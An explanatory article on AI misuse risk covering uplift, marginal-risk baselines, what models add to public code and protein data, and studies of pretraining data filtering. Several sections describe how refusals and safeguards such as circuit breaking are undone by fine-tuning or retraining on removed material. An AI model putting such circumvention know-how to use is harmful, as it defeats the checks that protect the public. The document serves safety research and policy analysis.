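# How generative models trained on public code, text and designs lower the cost of harmful content and attacks

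## What does it mean for a model to lower the cost of an attack?

A generative model is a program that learns patterns from many examples and produces new text, code, images or designs. Many of the examples come from public repositories, such as GitHub for code, arXiv for scientific papers and the Protein Data Bank for protein structures. Most people who use a generative model want help with a letter, a spreadsheet or a piece of software. A few want to defraud someone, break into a network or make a weapon, and the help they need often looks much like what other users need.

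Attackers had libraries, search engines and free software before they had models. A model can change the cost of an attack, meaning the money, time, skill and accomplices it takes. Any claim that a model has lowered this cost is a comparison with what the attacker could have done without it, and a good part of the disagreement about AI misuse comes from people using different baselines.

### How developers make a model, and how people reach it

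Developers collect examples from across the internet, clean them, remove duplicates and some of the harmful material, and then train a model on billions or trillions of them in a stage called pre-training. The model is a network of simple calculating units, and each connection between units has a strength, called its weight. During training, a language model predicts the next piece of a text. When the prediction is wrong, the training procedure adjusts the weights so that similar predictions will be better. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts.

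In post-training, developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on smaller, chosen sets of examples, and reward outputs that people rate well. They also teach it to refuse requests that look harmful, though further training can undo this.

A leading generative model now costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch, but little or nothing to use. An attacker therefore benefits from a huge amount of work gathering and sorting information, which someone else paid for to serve ordinary customers.

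A developer's control over a model depends on how the model is released. A hosted model runs only on the servers of its developer or another provider, and people use it over the internet. The provider can watch for abuse, block accounts, and fix a weak safeguard for everyone at once. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights, so anyone can download the model, run it on their own machines, and alter it, including by fine-tuning it to remove refusals. A site that distributes models can take down a harmful version, which deters casual users, but no one can recall the copies already downloaded. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open-weight models trail the best hosted ones by six months to a year. If that gap holds, supervising hosted models delays attackers by roughly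 that long, after which they may find a comparable ability in a model that nobody is monitoring.

People can also use a model as a chatbot or as an agent. A chatbot gives answers that the user has to act on, while an agent is a model with tools that let it act. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent as an AI that, with little or no human oversight, can plan towards a goal, adapt as it works through many uncertain steps, and act on its surroundings, for instance by creating files, doing things on the web or handing tasks to other agents. An agent may therefore do work that a chatbot's user would need the skill to do themselves.

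### What an attacker can save

Researchers call a technology dual-use when it serves both legitimate and harmful ends. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a set of draft guidelines from the US standards agency, takes its definition of a dual-use model from a 2023 executive order. The definition covers models that make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons substantially easier for non-experts to obtain or use, and models that enable powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws.

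The cost of an attack includes at least money, time, skill and people, and a model may reduce one without reducing the others. A fraudster saves money if a model replaces a paid translator. An experienced programmer saves time when a model drafts routine code that the programmer could have written unaided. A model can also make up for missing skill by producing something the person could not have made at all, and may be unable to check. Finally, a model can reduce the number of people an attack needs, which is worth more to an attacker than the saved wages because every accomplice might refuse, make a mistake or go to the police.

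An attacker can partly substitute one of these for another, for example by using money to hire skilled people or time to learn the skill. So the value of a saving depends on what the attacker is short of. A state intelligence service with its own linguists gains little from free translation, but it might gain a great deal from anything that multiplies the output of its few best specialists. The reverse could easily be true for a person working alone with no money but plenty of free time.

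This is why it matters whether a model lets novices do what experts could already do, or lets experts do more. Help for novices increases the number of people who can carry out a given attack. It doesn't make the worst possible attack any worse, but much of the world's safety depends on few people having both the skill and the wish to do serious harm, and making that skill easier to get weakens this protection. Help for experts leaves the number of capable attackers the same but lets each of them do more damage, or do the same damage more often. NIST makes a similar division and adds a third possibility, that a model supplies a method of harm nobody had before.

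The two effects require different evidence. A test on beginners can show a large benefit from a model that no professional would bother using. If beginners can't make use of a model's output, the same test can show no benefit even when the model would save a professional weeks. Agents make the two effects harder to separate, since a user who hands over a whole task needs less skill.

### Uplift and its baseline

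The increase in a person's ability to carry out a task, or the saving in effort, that comes from having a model is usually called uplift. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that research on human performance uses the word neutrally for any measurable improvement, while safety researchers are mainly interested in improvements that create or increase a danger. The paper recommends replacing the loose label "human uplift study" with a description that names the AI system, the outcome, the population and the comparison.

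*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) goes further and calls uplift a poorly defined notion that becomes clear only alongside an explicit threat model, which describes who the attacker is, what they want and what resources they have. The study also suggests that AI assistance does not always help, since invented details about the laboratory equipment badly confused volunteers who had an AI system.

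The other half of the comparison is the baseline, which is what the same person could do with search engines, manuals and existing software but no model. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) writes out an attack scenario and first estimates every quantity in it for a world without language models, using historical frequencies, past incidents and the judgement of specialists. It then makes the estimates for a world with models. The difference between the two is the marginal risk, meaning the additional risk, which can be enormous.

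Added risk should also be expressed in absolute terms. As *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out, a five percent increase in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a five percent increase in deaths from shark attacks. Similarly, a model that doubles the rate of a very rare crime may do less harm than one that raises the rate of an equally serious but common crime by a tenth.

### The marginal-risk argument

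The best-known case for insisting on a baseline comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, a position paper about open-weight models. In their view people were reaching opposite conclusions about the same models because each side was analysing a different part of the problem. They adapted a procedure from computer security, threat modelling, and asked that any study of misuse go through six steps:

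1. Identify the threat: what the misuse is, how it would happen, who would do it and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of this risk exists already, without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist already, technical ones such as spam filters as well as laws.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk, that is, of what the open model adds to the existing risk once the existing defences have done their work. The comparison can be with older technology such as web search, or with a hosted model.
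5. Ask how easily defenders could answer the addition, including with models of their own.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The procedure focuses on what a model adds to an attack rather than on what it can produce. A model that recites facts about a dangerous pathogen adds little if those facts are on Wikipedia, however alarming the demonstration looks. A persuasive fraudulent email still has to get past the email filter. The comparison does not always favour open models, because the safeguards on hosted models also fail, and Kapoor and colleagues warn against treating a hosted release as inherently safe.

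They then checked seven earlier studies against the six steps. Each study covered a different kind of misuse that people associated with open models, from phishing to biological weapons. Six of the seven had incomplete analyses, and four offered no evidence of marginal risk. In their post on the paper, Kapoor and colleagues single out a 2023 study by Gopal and others. That study examined what a malicious user could learn about pandemic pathogens from open models and recommended against the spread of model weights, but it did not compare the models' answers with what was already on the internet.

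That is a real gap, but the sample is only seven studies, one picked for each topic, and some of them were not designed to compare models with anything. Kapoor and colleagues note that an incomplete analysis may still be correct, but it does not by itself establish that open models have made things worse. When they applied their own procedure in early 2024, they judged the added risk to be low for the automated search for software flaws and considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent.

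These verdicts are dated, because a study that finds no uplift has tested only the models available at the time. The open models under discussion in early 2024 were ones like Llama 2, which Meta had released the year before, and a null result for Llama 2 is very weak evidence about an agent released two years later. Kapoor and colleagues anticipated this objection. They wrote that minimal marginal risk today does not prove that risks will not arise as the underlying assumptions change, and the sixth step lets readers see what those assumptions are.

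The reply is sound reasoning, and it means the framework should be applied again to each generation of models. It works less well for open release, because a published model stays available after its assessment is out of date. People keep fine-tuning the model and attaching new tools to it, so what they run two years later is no longer quite what anyone assessed. Kapoor and colleagues themselves say the framework cannot settle whether to release a model, because it provides no way to weigh benefits against risks or account for dangers that nobody has thought of yet.

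A further difficulty is that companies have since adopted marginal risk but do not all measure it from the same baseline. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from an AI governance research centre, lists four options: human performance, the state of the world at some earlier date, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. The last two rise with every release, while the first two stay roughly fixed.

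*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that when the baseline rises with each release, every new model can look safe next to the last while the total risk becomes unacceptable. If, for illustration, each release added 5 percent to the existing risk, the total would be 63 percent higher after ten releases. GovAI and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) both compare the effect to slowly boiling a frog. This is not an argument against having a baseline, but a claim of "no significant marginal risk" is incomplete unless it names the comparison. To judge whether models as a whole have lowered the cost of attacks, the comparison has to be a world without the models.

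### Why help matters most at the bottleneck

Even when measured against the right baseline, a large saving on one task can be a small saving on the whole attack. NIST notes that harming public safety often takes a chain of tasks, that models help with only some of them, and that the rest may require physical equipment, a means of distribution or interaction with the physical world.

A hypothetical project has three stages, which take 10, 30 and 60 hours and have success probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. All three must succeed, and every attempt takes the full 100 hours even if an early stage fails. If the probabilities are independent, an attempt has a 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.09 chance of success. One success therefore takes an average of 100 ÷ 0.09, or about 1,111 hours.

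| What the help does | Hours per attempt | Chance of success | Hours per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the baseline) | 100 | 0.09 | 1,111 |
| Halves the hours of the first stage | 95 | 0.09 | 1,056 |
| Does the first stage instantly and without fail | 90 | 0.10 | 900 |
| Halves the hours of the last stage | 70 | 0.09 | 778 |
| Doubles the chance of the last stage | 100 | 0.18 | 556 |
| Makes the last stage certain | 100 | 0.45 | 222 |

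A test of the first stage alone would correctly show that the model halves the work in that stage, but this reduces the total work by only 5 percent. Even a model that completed the first stage instantly and never failed would leave 900 hours of work. Raising the chance of success in the last stage from 0.2 to 0.4, which is still low, would halve the total.

Doubling the middle stage's chance of success would help just as much, because the chances multiply. But that stage would then be certain to succeed and could not improve further, while the last stage's chance could still rise fivefold. The bottleneck is the stage where the attacker's current ability falls furthest short of what success requires. This holds even if some attempts take less than 100 hours. If the attacker stops as soon as a stage fails, an attempt takes 64 hours on average and a success takes about 711. Halving the first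 stage's hours then reduces the time per success to 656 hours, while doubling the last stage's chance reduces it to 356.

The bottleneck in an attack may not be the part that a model does well. On disinformation, Kapoor and colleagues expected distributing propaganda to cost more than writing it, so a model that writes for free would save a propagandist less than it seems. The bottleneck also differs between attackers. In the example, a complete novice with no chance of passing the last stage will never succeed, however much time a model saves on the first two. If a model raises that last chance from zero to 0.05, a success takes the novice about 4,444 hours on average. An expert would consider that far too long, but a determined person could put in the time.

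## What do models take from public material, and what do they add to it?

Whether a model can help at the bottleneck of an attack depends on what it adds to material the attacker could already find. Models do at least five different things with what they have learned, and a search engine does only the first of them well. The common view that models add nothing, because they learned from public text that anyone could search, is therefore true of only some outputs.

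A harmless example shows the differences. A birdwatcher who cannot program has ten years of sightings in a spreadsheet and wants a map of where each species appears in spring. Everything she needs is public, including free mapping software on GitHub and its manuals.

### Recall

Models can reproduce some of their training text word for word. Training rewards them for correctly predicting the next piece of text, and storing a passage is an effective way to predict it when it appears thousands of times, as a famous poem or a standard software licence does. Models usually retain less of a text that appears only once, so they may get the gist right and the details wrong. Recall therefore tends to be most reliable for the material that is easiest to find elsewhere, though there are exceptions, such as a page that its owner has since deleted. A model that recites the mapping manual saves the birdwatcher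 a few minutes at most, and the sceptics would be right if models did nothing more than recite.

Recall also makes ability harder to measure, because a model may score well on a test whose answers were in its training data. Testers avoid this problem by using material newer than that data. OpenAI was concerned that exposure to older material had affected its GPT-6 Astra model's scores on the usual tests, so it added a test built from material from June to August 2026.

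### Gathering and adapting

The birdwatcher's answer is spread across several pages. One covers how to load a spreadsheet into a program, another covers how to turn map references into latitude and longitude, and someone on a forum warns that two of the tools are incompatible. To find these with a search engine, she would have to know that her problem is called coordinate conversion. With a model, she can describe the problem in her own words and get one set of instructions. She no longer has to find and sort through the pages herself, but she now depends on the model to choose well.

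A model with tools can gather material that it never memorised. heise online's *OpenAI introduces GPT-Rosalind* describes a model for biology research that can reach more than 50 scientific tools and data sources through a plug-in. This saves time for a specialist who already knows most of them, and it may introduce an outsider to sources they had never heard of. Specialising the model brought uneven gains. On a benchmark for literature review and protocol design, it beat OpenAI's general model GPT-5.4 in six of eleven tasks.

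Models can also adapt public code. Suppose somebody has published a program that maps butterfly records, and a birdwatcher who can't program wants to map bird records stored in a different kind of file. A programmer could alter the program in an hour, but the birdwatcher could not alter it at all. Free code has always been most useful to people who can change it, so a model that makes the changes makes all of that code more useful to people who can't.

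Models also add to public material outside software. OpenAI, working with the biotechnology company Retro Biosciences, used a small model specialised for proteins to design new variants of the Yamanaka factors, a well-known and publicly documented set of proteins that turn adult cells back into stem cells. In laboratory dishes, markers showing that this change was under way reached more than 50 times the level produced by the natural versions.

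### Explaining and correcting

The birdwatcher runs her program, and the map shows her sightings in the Indian Ocean. She gives the model the code and describes the map, and learns from its reply that she has swapped latitude and longitude. She could not have learned this from a manual, because its author never saw her mistake. Without a model, she would have to ask a patient friend or post on a forum, where a reply may take a day. The difference is larger for someone with a criminal purpose, because a knowledgeable friend may ask what the work is for.

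Help with troubleshooting is probably the least like a search. It also depends on the user noticing and describing what went wrong. Birds in the sea are an obvious error, but a failed laboratory procedure may leave only a clear liquid that shows no sign of the problem. If the model guesses at the cause, it can mislead a beginner further.

A model can work from measurements instead of a user's description. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes how the company and Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory. The model proposed experiments, received the results and chose what to try next, and the project cut the cost of producing a protein by 40 percent. But The Decoder reported that this result came from a single protein and a single production system, and that when the team tried twelve other proteins, a common detection method found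 only six. People still had to handle reagents and improve the protocols.

### Inferring what no document states

A model does more than repeat what it read if it can learn something that none of its training documents states. Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether models can do this in *Connecting the Dots*. They were concerned that a developer filtering training data might delete every statement of a dangerous fact and still leave hints from which a model could work it out.

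Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on distances and compass directions between well-known cities and five places with made-up names such as "City 50337". City 50337 was Paris, but none of the training examples included that fact. They then asked the model which city it was, what country it was in and what people ate there, without showing it the distances again. To answer, the model had to combine evidence from many training examples with geography it had learned before the fine-tuning.

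The other four tasks hid different kinds of fact. The results in the table are for GPT-3.5.

| Task | What the training examples showed | What they left unstated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | Distances and directions from a coded place to known cities | Which city it was | Named the right city 56% of the time |
| Coins | Single flips of named coins | How biased each coin was | Low accuracy, but answers separated coins with a 0.7 and a 0.8 chance of heads in 22 of 24 trained models |
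| Functions | Inputs and outputs of 19 arithmetic functions with random names | The formula | Wrote most of the simple formulas, struggled with more complex ones |
| Mixture of Functions | Inputs and outputs from either of two unnamed functions | Which two functions | Better than the baseline, poor in absolute terms |
| Parity Learning | Whether sums of hidden zeros and ones were odd or even | Each hidden value | Gave the correct value an average probability of 80% |

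The experiment's design makes it unlikely that the model simply recalled the answers. The place names were random numbers, and the known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres from the hidden one. Treutlein and colleagues also added noise to the distances so they wouldn't match figures the model had memorised. To account for lucky guesses, they checked how often the model gave the same answer when asked about a different coded place.

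An ordinary GPT-3.5 given up to 200 of the examples in its prompt essentially failed on Locations, Coins and Parity Learning. This suggests that the fine-tuned models had worked out the hidden facts during training, not when they were questioned. The comparison is a little unfair because the models were not allowed to write out any reasoning about the examples, which can matter on such tasks. A person with a map and a pair of compasses, for example, could find Paris from a few distances.

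Paris was also easy to identify for other reasons. The Locations models saw 25,225 training examples, about 5,000 for each hidden city, in a data set that contained nothing else. Hints about a real secret would be few, inconsistent and buried in unrelated text. Treutlein and colleagues make the same point, and add that results varied from run to run and with the wording of the question. They thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to show this ability where it would matter for safety. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both, so that judgement may not hold for later models.

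Later work found the same ability, and it was just as uneven. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, trained GPT-4o on descriptions of three fictitious chatbots, without any sample conversations. Pangolin always answers in German, Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. When shown a few replies in German and asked its name, the model often answered Pangolin. It did badly on the other two, and was less likely to name Axolotl after seeing Axolotl's replies than before. It described the behaviour correctly more often than it gave the right name.

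In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) measured how much training data this kind of silent inference requires. They trained small models from scratch on invented facts about people, then asked questions that required chaining the facts together, such as who is the teacher of Jennifer's instructor. The models had to answer without writing down intermediate steps. On the larger of two data sets, about 20,000 practice questions were enough for chains of two facts, but chains of three took about 200,000 and chains of four about two million.

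Longer chains needed more training questions because they allow more combinations of relationships. With 20 kinds of relationship, there are 400 two-step chains and 160,000 four-step chains. When Yao and colleagues held the first two relationships constant, the original 20,000 questions were enough for four-step chains too. Teaching the short chains first also reduced the number of extra questions needed, but did not eliminate the need for them.

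These models are tiny by current standards, but the rule against written steps matters more than their size. Current models can write out their reasoning, and an agent can look up the fact needed for each step, which avoids most of the difficulty that Yao and colleagues measured. Models are therefore better at combining scattered clues in practice than tests that forbid written steps suggest. This process is also easier to supervise, at least on a hosted model, because the searches and written steps leave a record.

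### Decades of data for the price of a download

The public material discussed so far is text and code, which mostly took their authors time to produce, whereas each entry in a scientific database may require months of laboratory work. The clearest example of a model turning such a database into a cheap tool comes from the Protein Data Bank.

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Reading the order of the amino acids is fairly cheap, but finding the shape has meant growing crystals and firing X-rays at them, or using magnetic resonance or electron microscopes. The public archive of these structures opened in 1971 with seven, according to Burley, in *Economics of Biodata Archiving*, and it now holds more than 230,000, all free for anyone to use.

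Berman and Burley (2025), in *Protein Data Bank (PDB)*, put the cost of replacing the 214,070 structures the archive held in 2023 at about $21 billion. Such figures multiply the number of structures by an assumed average cost, which RCSB PDB's *Impact*, a page from the archive's US data centre, gives as $100,000. Slides that RCSB PDB (2016) prepared for an earlier estimate give a range of $50,000 to more than $250,000 per structure, which would put the 2023 total between about $11 billion and $54 billion. Berman and Burley both belong to the organisation that runs the US centre and has to justify its funding, so they have an interest in a high estimate. Even the lowest total is far more than the cost of serving one visitor to the US centre's website for a year, which was about 30 cents in 2023.

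The archive gave machine learning a long list of worked examples, each pairing a protein chain with its shape. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold2 learned from them to predict the shapes of chains that no one had examined. In 2020 it came first in an international test of structure prediction, with accuracy often comparable to that of lower-resolution experiments. Predictions for nearly every known protein sequence are now free online. For thale cress, a small plant that geneticists often study, experiments cover about 4 percent of the proteins and predictions cover the rest. Two of AlphaFold2's developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with David Baker, who designs proteins, and all three acknowledged the archive's role.

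When a model predicts the structure of a new protein, it adds something nobody could have looked up in the archive. But it can do this only because other people paid for the examples it learned from, and it is limited roughly to the kinds of structure they paid for. Berman and Burley point out that predictions remain less accurate than good experiments and cannot yet match even low-resolution ones for large assemblies of several molecules. What a model can make cheap also depends a good deal on what people have chosen to publish. Berman and Burley say that drug companies hold a hundred thousand or more unpublished structures of proteins bound to small molecules, and that AI tools for drug design may depend on the release of some of them.

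AlphaFold also complicates the baseline for measuring what a 2026 chatbot adds to work on proteins, because the chatbot's users already had access to free structure predictions.

### Are the outputs still only recombinations?

Models now produce results that were unknown before and hold up when somebody checks them. This is a more useful test of novelty than whether an output is a recombination, because in one sense every output is. A new protein uses the same twenty amino acids as the old ones, and a new proof uses known symbols, whether a person or a model produces them.

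The clearest cases of models adding to public material come from mathematics, where they have helped find results that no search could have turned up because the results did not yet exist. By July 2026 a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that it was extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, found with the company's model Claude. The proof was written in a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the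 Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

Biology is a harder test because a design that looks right on a computer can fail in the lab. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on 24 November 2026, describes general-purpose models that design proteins by reasoning and writing code. In the first laboratory round, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to bind to five targets, and the protein company Onava made and tested 322 of them. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), reports that 35 bound, or 10.9 percent.

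The successes were spread unevenly across targets. *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), from the Japanese site oaoage, reports that one target accounted for 18 of the 35 successes and another for only one. GPT-6.2 designed the shapes, while specialised models supplied the amino-acid sequences and picked which candidates to test. The second round was closer to adaptation. The team redesigned the binding loops of six existing antibody fragments, and 128 of the 182 new versions bound (about 70 percent), which suggests that starting from something that already works helps a lot.

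Memorization may still explain part of this. OpenAI acknowledges that it may have affected some of the computer benchmarks, and several of the laboratory targets are well-studied drug targets, so the training data probably described molecules that bind them. But copying is a poor explanation for dozens of newly designed proteins that worked when made, so models can do more than repeat what anyone could look up.

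### Why a new result is not yet uplift

The protein tests show why attackers have not necessarily gained a great deal. The specialist design tool RFdiffusion had already achieved a success rate of 19 percent in its original paper, as 凤凰网 notes. That figure and GPT-6.2's success rate come from separate experiments, so the gap between them means little, but they show that a skilled user had a good alternative before GPT-6.2. For that user, the new model may add nothing. Any gain is more likely to go to someone who could not have operated the specialist tool and can now describe a design in plain language. A success rate for designs cannot measure that gain because it has no baseline.

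The other obstacle is checking the designs, because a designer has to make a protein to test it, whereas a computer can confirm a mathematical proof. At a success rate of 10.9 percent, a designer needs to test about 26 candidates for a 95 percent chance that at least one binds, and more on a hard target. Most designs don't work, and somebody without a laboratory can't tell which ones do. Binding is also only an early step towards a medicine, which would require showing that the protein is stable, acts only on its target and does something useful once attached. The OpenAI tests did not establish any of these.

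A professional mathematician guided the work on the Riemann hypothesis, and an established company ran the protein experiments. Both cases show that models can help experts do more, but they are weak evidence about what a novice can do. Trials in which people work in laboratories are needed to test whether models help with real laboratory tasks.

Evidence that a model only recombines public material would not show that it is harmless. Most frauds and break-ins rely on methods that have worked for years, and the people attempting them usually lack skill, time or help rather than original ideas. A model without new ideas of its own could still help them by gathering old material, adapting it to a particular victim and correcting mistakes along the way. For most attackers, these abilities are likely to matter more than the ability to invent new methods.

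## Does removing dangerous material from the training data remove the ability?

The most direct way to measure how much a model's ability depends on particular public material is to train the same model twice, once with the material and once without it, and compare the two. In this matched pair, the data is the only planned difference. Comparing models from different companies proves little, because they also differ in size, design and much else. Some developers use data filtering, the removal of chosen material before training, as a safeguard.

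Few people outside the large companies can afford the experiment, because it means paying for pre-training at least twice. Stella Biderman of the research group EleutherAI had the idea for the best-known public version. She told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI and Anthropic have the resources for such work but avoid revealing details of their pre-training because of competition and the risk of copyright problems.

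### Models that never read the material

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models with the same design and 6.9 billion parameters, or weights. They trained each model on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model was trained on the full collection of text, and the others on versions from which they had removed documents on dual-use biology.

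The filter has two stages. A program first searches each document for terms on a list, such as "pathogen", and clears any document that contains fewer than two of them. This step cleared 91.58 percent of the main collection. A small language model, trained on examples that experts helped label, can then read the rest and separate hazardous subjects from ordinary biology. Because the word search takes so little computing power, filtering used less than 1 percent as much as training.

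For the main collection, O'Brien and colleagues skipped the second stage and removed every document the word list caught, which was 8.42 percent of the total. They varied the filter only for the last part of training, which used higher-quality text. The word list alone removed 9.36 percent of those documents, while the two stages together removed 4.96 percent, because the second stage classified nearly half of what the word list had caught as harmless.

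A public test of real weapons knowledge would itself be dangerous, so O'Brien and colleagues used a proxy, a benchmark called WMDP-Bio. Experts wrote its questions to be harmless in themselves but close to hazardous knowledge. Always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46 percent, compared with an expected 25 percent for random guessing, so they made two stricter versions. One left out the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The other measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately, without showing it the options together.

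The filtered models did no better than chance on the second version and scored well below the unfiltered model on the first. The team saw no apparent loss on tests of common sense, reading comprehension and 53 academic subjects outside biology. Factual knowledge of a narrow subject therefore depended heavily on a small part of the public material.

Anthropic's experiment found a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and accuracy on related questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. They describe this as a 33 percent reduction because guessing would score 25 percent, so the model's margin over guessing shrank by a third. The unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above guessing, so its accuracy had little room to fall. O'Brien and colleagues'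 unfiltered model answered half of the WMDP-Bio questions correctly, which made a loss much easier to see.

The team then tested whether further training would restore the missing knowledge. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps (small adjustments of the weights) of retraining on about 300 million tokens of related biology, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after pre-training had withstood. One such safeguard, called circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. It failed quickly even when the team retrained the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles. This is probably because safeguards added later leave the knowledge in the weights, so retraining only has to uncover it, whereas a filtered model has to learn the subject.

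### Why the models could still use what they had not learned

O'Brien and colleagues also gave their models an open-book test of 1,000 questions, each paired with a scientific paper's summary that contained the answer. The filtered models did well. The filter had removed facts about a few subjects, but models learn from nearly all their other training data how to read a passage and answer questions about it. Similarly, a model trained without the mapping manual could still help the birdwatcher if she pasted the manual into her question.

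Filtering therefore mainly limits what a model can recall from training. It does much less to stop a model from gathering, adapting and explaining material that someone supplies or an agent finds on the web. Circuit breaking impaired the models' performance on the open-book test, so the two safeguards partly make up for each other's weaknesses. However, no combination the team tried withstood every attack.

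O'Brien and colleagues suggested that a model with a search tool would give limited extra help, because a person could use the same tool without the model. This is reasonable for someone who can understand the search results, but less convincing for a beginner, who may need the model to explain a technical paper far more than to find it. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien has since worried that the work painted "a too rosy picture of data filtering". He explained that in the summer of 2025 models gave no obvious extra help to attackers who already had search tools or the relevant data.

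### Larger models lose more

The evidence so far suggests that larger models do not work around the gaps, even though they learn more from less data. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained language models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Models of this size are too weak to show any dangerous ability, so they used medical knowledge as a stand-in and tried to remove it while keeping knowledge of biology.

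Rathi and Radford compared filtering out whole documents with filtering out individual tokens. If an article about a water-saving farm contains one sentence on food poisoning, a token filter can remove that sentence and keep the rest. When both methods reduced a model's medical knowledge by the same amount, removing tokens did less damage to its knowledge of biology.

Both filters had more effect on larger models. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model with token filtering predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, the figure was about one thirtieth. These ratios make the difference between the models' answers seem larger than it is, because prediction improves slowly as computing power grows. But the filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and one filtered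 model described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

In October 2026, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and elsewhere reported a similar pattern in protein models, which learn from chains of amino acids much as a chatbot learns from sentences. For *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They used four filters, each removing everything the narrower ones did and more. The first removed proteins from viruses that infect humans. The second covered viruses that infect any organism whose cells have a nucleus, the third covered all viruses, and the fourth also removed closely related proteins from other organisms.

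In one test, the models predicted how mutations change what a protein does. The table shows how much better the largest model's predictions matched laboratory measurements than the smallest model's did, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Proteins in the test | Model trained on everything | Model trained without viral proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Viral | +0.196 | +0.071 |
| Non-viral | +0.232 | +0.231 |

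As the models grew, the filtered ones improved on viral proteins only about a third as much as the unfiltered ones, so the gap widened. Filtering barely reduced performance on other proteins, and it made the two largest models slightly better at predicting which parts of a non-viral protein touch.

Filtering reduced performance on viral proteins unevenly. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for roughly three quarters of the lost ability to predict viral sequences. The unfiltered models were best at this family, so their performance on it had the most room to fall. For several other families, the change in mutation prediction was slight or too uncertain to determine. Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, and their type of model is relatively poor at viruses, so stronger models might show a different pattern. They also had no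 way to measure how a lower score affects the risk of harm.

All these models are small compared with current chatbots. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from a few examples that slip past a filter or that it finds with a search tool. The ability to infer facts from scattered evidence would also make filtering less effective. Nobody has published a matched comparison at the scale where a reversal would be most likely to appear.

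### Making the loss last

Someone who has the removed data can undo filtering with modest resources. This matters most for open-weight models, and O'Brien now considers filtering alone insufficient for them.

O'Brien and colleagues tried to make the loss more durable by training models on documents with deliberately false biology, but found no convincing benefit over filtering alone. The false documents often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps by making the models familiar enough with biological language to guess better.

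Active suppression has worked better. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) note in *DETER* that filtering gives a model no direct signal about the removed subject, so the model keeps whatever it learns about that subject from the remaining text. They filtered out medical documents and then, at intervals during pre-training, used some of them to train the model to predict medical text badly.

Restoring medical knowledge to the model with 113 million parameters took about three times as much retraining as it did after filtering alone. For the model with about a billion parameters, it took 20 times as much. When another method suppressed the same knowledge after pre-training at the larger size, restoring it took only about 1.5 times as much, so suppressing the knowledge during pre-training seems to matter.

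At the largest size, the model's general ability to predict text hardly changed. Performance in biology, the subject closest to medicine, fell somewhat more than under filtering alone but less than under token filtering. Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge that every model eventually regained its medical knowledge and that the amount of retraining was small in absolute terms. Even twenty times as much retraining may still be little. The growth with model size is more promising, but it comes from four model sizes and one harmless subject.

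### The price for legitimate science

The finding that filtered models lose nothing elsewhere holds only if "elsewhere" excludes legitimate work on the filtered subject. In the protein study, a lower score on viruses counts as success, but it also makes the model worse for a vaccine researcher, who needs the same ability to predict how a virus may mutate.

A filter can also weaken a model's knowledge of related, harmless subjects. When Chen and colleagues made their filter more aggressive, it mainly harmed knowledge of ordinary chemistry and biology. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) explains that this happens because hazardous and harmless knowledge share vocabulary, concepts and causal explanations. It proposes marking hazardous sentences in the training text instead of removing them, so that the model keeps the knowledge and developers can still teach it what to refuse. Chen and colleagues had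 already objected to earlier methods that label material this way, because the model still learns the harmful content and a determined user may be able to extract it.

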